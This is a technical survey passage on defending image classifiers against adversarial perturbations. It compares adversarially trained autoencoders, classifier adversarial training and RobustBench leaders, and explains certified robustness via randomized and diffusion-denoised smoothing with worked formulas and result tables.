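Adversarial training can make an autoencoder defense hold against end-to-end PGD, at least up to the budget used in training. Adversarially training the classifier itself works slightly better, so a robust autoencoder's main advantage is that it can protect several classifiers. Randomized smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction, but only for small ℓ2 budgets.

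### Training the autoencoder against end-to-end attacks

Liao and colleagues trained their guided denoiser on attacked images that they had computed in advance, and end-to-end PGD later reduced its accuracy to zero. Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, instead generate new attacks on the whole system throughout training. They call the result AdvAE. The classifier g stays frozen, and each update of the autoencoder r works like this:

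1. Run PGD through the autoencoder and the classifier to find a perturbation δ.
2. Hold δ fixed and compute the classification loss on the reconstruction of x + δ.
3. Adjust the autoencoder's weights φ to lower that loss.

The full objective also penalizes changes to clean images:

minimize over φ the average of [ max over δ of L(g(r(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(r(x), x) ],

where D measures the difference between two images. The weight λ is 1 for CIFAR-10. It is 0 for MNIST, where clean accuracy was high without the penalty.

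Step 2 holds δ fixed even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't hold exactly, because networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

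These are the accuracies that Li, Tian and colleagues measured on 1,000 test images with attacks on the whole system, in percent:

| Dataset and attack | No defense | Guided denoiser | AdvAE | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.6 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.3 (0 to 1) | 41.1 | 57.1 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.3 (0 to 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
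| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.2 | 83.3 | 63.5 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 22.6 | 18.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10.4 | 9.7 | 43.6 | 48.2 |

On MNIST, accuracy under PGD is either 1.3% or 94.8%, depending on whether the attacks are generated afresh. The defense also works on CIFAR-10, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

The paper gives the PGD budget for CIFAR-10 as 1/255, which is probably a misprint for 8/255. The attack takes ten steps of 1/255, which would make little sense if the first step could reach the limit. Adversarial training at such a small budget also shouldn't lower the classifier's clean accuracy by 18 points.

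All the accuracies under PGD are probably somewhat too high, because the tests used the same attack settings as the training (40 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10). Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost about four more points of accuracy when the attack went from 40 steps to 100 steps with 20 restarts.

Li, Tian and colleagues also report 82.7% accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini–Wagner attack and call this substantial robustness. But they mention no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the high accuracy, as with DeepFool, suggests that the attack failed. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded, reducing accuracy to 0.2%.

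### Reusing the autoencoder with other classifiers

Li, Tian and colleagues trained an MNIST autoencoder with one convolutional classifier, called X, and then placed it in front of four others without further training. They also trained a second autoencoder with three classifiers at once (X, A and B). The table gives accuracy under end-to-end PGD on each new combination, with clean accuracy in parentheses:

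| Classifier | Autoencoder trained with X | Autoencoder trained with X, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 90.7% (98.1%) | 95.7% (99.0%) |
| B, convolutional | 88.2% (96.8%) | 93.8% (99.1%) |
| C, convolutional | 90.9% (96.5%) | 93.4% (97.9%) |
| D, fully connected | 71.8% (79.7%) | 85.4% (95.0%) |

With λ = 0, nothing in the objective required the reconstructions to look like digits. The other convolutional classifiers could still classify them, so the autoencoder had not just learned an encoding that only X could use. Classifier D lost about 20 points before any attack and only eight more under PGD, which suggests that its main problem was how unfamiliar the reconstructions looked. Training with several classifiers largely fixed this, even though D was not among them.

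This reuse is the best argument for the method. Li, Tian and colleagues say adversarial training typically takes 10 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and a defender would otherwise have to repeat it for each classifier. They did not test reuse on CIFAR-10, where they expect it to be harder.

### Training the classifier behind a fixed autoencoder

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, do the reverse. They train a small autoencoder on clean images, freeze it, and then train the classifier on PGD perturbations computed through both networks. Their CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three layers with three 3×3 filters each, or about 250 weights. It has no bottleneck and is trained without noise.

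The reported gains are enormous. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, in percent:

| Attack | PGD training alone | PGD training with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| FGSM | 58.7 | 79.2 |
| PGD | 53.5 | 82.2 |
| AutoAttack | 48.5 | 82.2 |
| PGD, transferred from a ResNet-34 | 61.3 | 61.1 |
| PGD, transferred from a VGG-16 | 63.5 | 62.1 |

The last two rows show that the 82.2% is not real robustness, because transferred perturbations lower accuracy to 61.1%. FGSM also lowers accuracy more than PGD and AutoAttack do, which is another sign that the direct attacks did not work properly.

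The most likely explanation is that the attacks in the first four rows ignored the autoencoder. Li, Yin and colleagues don't say this directly, but they do say that the autoencoder "must remain undetected by the adversary" and that attacking both networks as a unit would greatly weaken the defense. Adding the autoencoder also raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a student network trained by ordinary distillation, without adversarial training, from 1.9% to 77.7%, which supports the same explanation.

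Li, Yin and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder at random from a large group and keeping others in reserve to replace any that an attacker discovers. MagNet relied on a similar idea, which Carlini and Wagner defeated by attacking 32 autoencoders at once. Li, Yin and colleagues also compare their 84.7% accuracy under PGD, for a larger network, with 46.8% for DiffPure. That comparison is unfair if only the DiffPure attack took the purifier into account.

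When both classifiers trained for 110 epochs, the autoencoder made almost no difference under transferred attacks, which treat both columns alike. When they trained for 200 epochs, it raised accuracy by two to five points under transferred PGD and AutoAttack perturbations, but by less than one point under Carlini–Wagner.

### What does the reconstruction add?

For an attacker with full access, an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a deeper classifier, so the autoencoder could help simply by adding capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs much larger networks than ordinary training. Their smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD perturbations they assigned every image to the same class. A fair test would therefore compare the combined model with a plain classifier enlarged by the same number of weights. Neither of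 the two studies above reports this comparison.

The available evidence suggests that reconstruction adds little to a classifier that is already robust. AdvAE did slightly worse than direct adversarial training on both datasets. PixelDefend did not improve an adversarially trained classifier, and the realistic image codec in *Keep It Real* lowered the accuracy of all 11 robust models it was tested with. A trained autoencoder makes more sense when the defender can't retrain the classifier or has many classifiers to protect.

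### Accuracy beyond the training budget

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks with PGD at a range of budgets. The training budget was 0.3 for MNIST, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, and 8 for CIFAR-10, on a 0-to-255 scale. At smaller budgets, accuracy was at least as high as at the training budget. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3.

A likely reason for the sharp drop is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. With a budget of 0.3, an attacked black pixel is at most 0.3 and an attacked white one is at least 0.7, so a network can undo most of the damage by treating everything below some threshold as black. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 works during training, so training doesn't favour one near 0.5. If the learned threshold is just above 0.3, a slightly larger budget defeats it. Colour photographs have no such gap between pixel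 values, and Mądry and colleagues mention a sharp drop only for MNIST.

This curve is a useful comparison for the oblivious tests of Waghela and colleagues, in which accuracy stayed at about 90% up to ε = 0.40. Even a network that has stayed robust against many strong attacks at ε = 0.3 fails soon above that budget, so a curve that stays flat well beyond it is suspect. AdvAE was trained with the same attack and budget and may well have a similar limit, but Li, Tian and colleagues tested it at only one PGD budget per dataset.

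Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure the whole curve in a different way. They use attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, and record its size d(x). Accuracy at any budget is then

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε,

where an image misclassified without any perturbation has d(x) = 0. One set of attacks gives the entire curve, which is still an upper bound but can never rise with ε.

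They applied this to 30 adversarially trained networks and found that the ranking depends heavily on the budget. When they moved away from the usual budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two in the ℓ∞ ranking. The best defense at 8/255 may therefore not be the best at 16/255.

### The best current results

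RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger adaptive attack, if someone has reported one. As of July 2026, its newest entry dated from 2024, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. These are the top models:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
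| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All four use MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a step added to an adversarially trained network after training. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal features around their average values. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. Suppressing these variations could also make gradients less informative, so the gain is less certain than the original 73.7%.

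These networks do far better than any purifier tested with a strong end-to-end attack. DiffPure kept about 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and between 22% and 34% on ImageNet at the same budgets. The classifiers behind DiffPure were smaller and not adversarially trained, so the gap does not isolate the effect of purification.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The top CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, and the top ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, adversarially trained models are on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

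### Randomized smoothing

All the figures above are upper bounds. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a method for computing a lower bound. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

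Suppose f gives class A on a fraction p_A of noisy copies, and the next most common class on a fraction p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, it grows to 1.16.

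The formula works because a small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The worst possible classifier for the defender has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. With that classifier, moving the cloud by a distance d lowers p_A from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which lowers p_A to exactly 50%, where the two classes tie.

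This calculation uses no attack or gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. The evaluator has to estimate p_A and p_B from a finite number of copies, and uses conservative estimates so that the radius is correct with high probability.

### Denoised smoothing

Ordinary classifiers handle heavy noise badly, which makes p_A and the radius small. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, therefore put a denoiser in front of the classifier:

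f(x + n) = g(r(x + n)), where n is the Gaussian noise.

This is a reconstruction defense, but the denoiser's task is easier than in the earlier ones. It only needs to remove random noise that the defender added, and the guarantee covers the perturbation. A poor denoiser gives a small certified radius, but it can't make the guarantee false.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers to reduce pixel error, to preserve the classifier's original answer, or to do one and then the other. With a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one. It was still 31% when they trained the denoiser using other classifiers in place of the target, so they could also protect commercial image-recognition services without seeing their weights.

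Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model, and the classifier with a much stronger one. They match the model's noise level to σ and run a single denoising step. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the given size:

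| Noise σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Papers usually report the best figure in each column, which gives a curve that falls from 71.1% to 13.1%. But a defender has to choose one noise level, and no single level achieves the whole curve.

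The zeros come from the limited number of noisy copies. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.9993. That limits the radius to about 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. The zeros mean that the method can't rule out successful attacks with larger perturbations, not that such attacks exist.

Diffusion models were better denoisers partly because they are trained on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate when a standard diffusion model denoised the images first, and 60.1% accurate when the denoising model was trained only at that noise level.

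A single denoising step also worked better than the usual long sequence of steps. The long sequence produced sharper images but sometimes introduced details from another class. The fresh noise added at each step seems to be responsible, since a multi-step method without it did better than a single step. At σ = 1.0, this multi-step method raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%.

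### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The certified radius is an ℓ2 distance, and most of the experiments on autoencoders use ℓ∞ budgets. Changing all d values of an image by ε gives an ℓ2 size of ε√d, so a radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. These are the best certified accuracies of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues with their radii converted in this way:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget (0 to 255) |
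|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 79.3% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65.5% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 36.4% | 4.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1% | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 54.3% | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 13.1% | 2.0 |

Covering the customary ℓ∞ budgets of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet would require radii of about 1.7 and 6.1. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of one brightness step to only about 11% of the values. The system may well resist larger ℓ∞ perturbations in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

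More noise would extend the radius but lower clean accuracy. The ImageNet classifier is 88.6% accurate on its own, 82.8% with σ = 0.25 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with 10,000 copies would require σ ≥ 1.9. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training the classifier further on denoised images, which raised clean accuracy from 88.1% to 91.2% at σ = 0.25. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the classifier's original training images.

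Certification is slow as well. On CIFAR-10 it uses 100,000 noisy copies per image, which takes about two minutes at the reported speed of 825 copies per second on an A100 graphics processor. On ImageNet it uses 10,000 copies per image at 1.5 seconds each, which takes about four hours. A defender who needs only a prediction, without a certified radius, can use far fewer copies, but the system has to abstain if the vote is too close.
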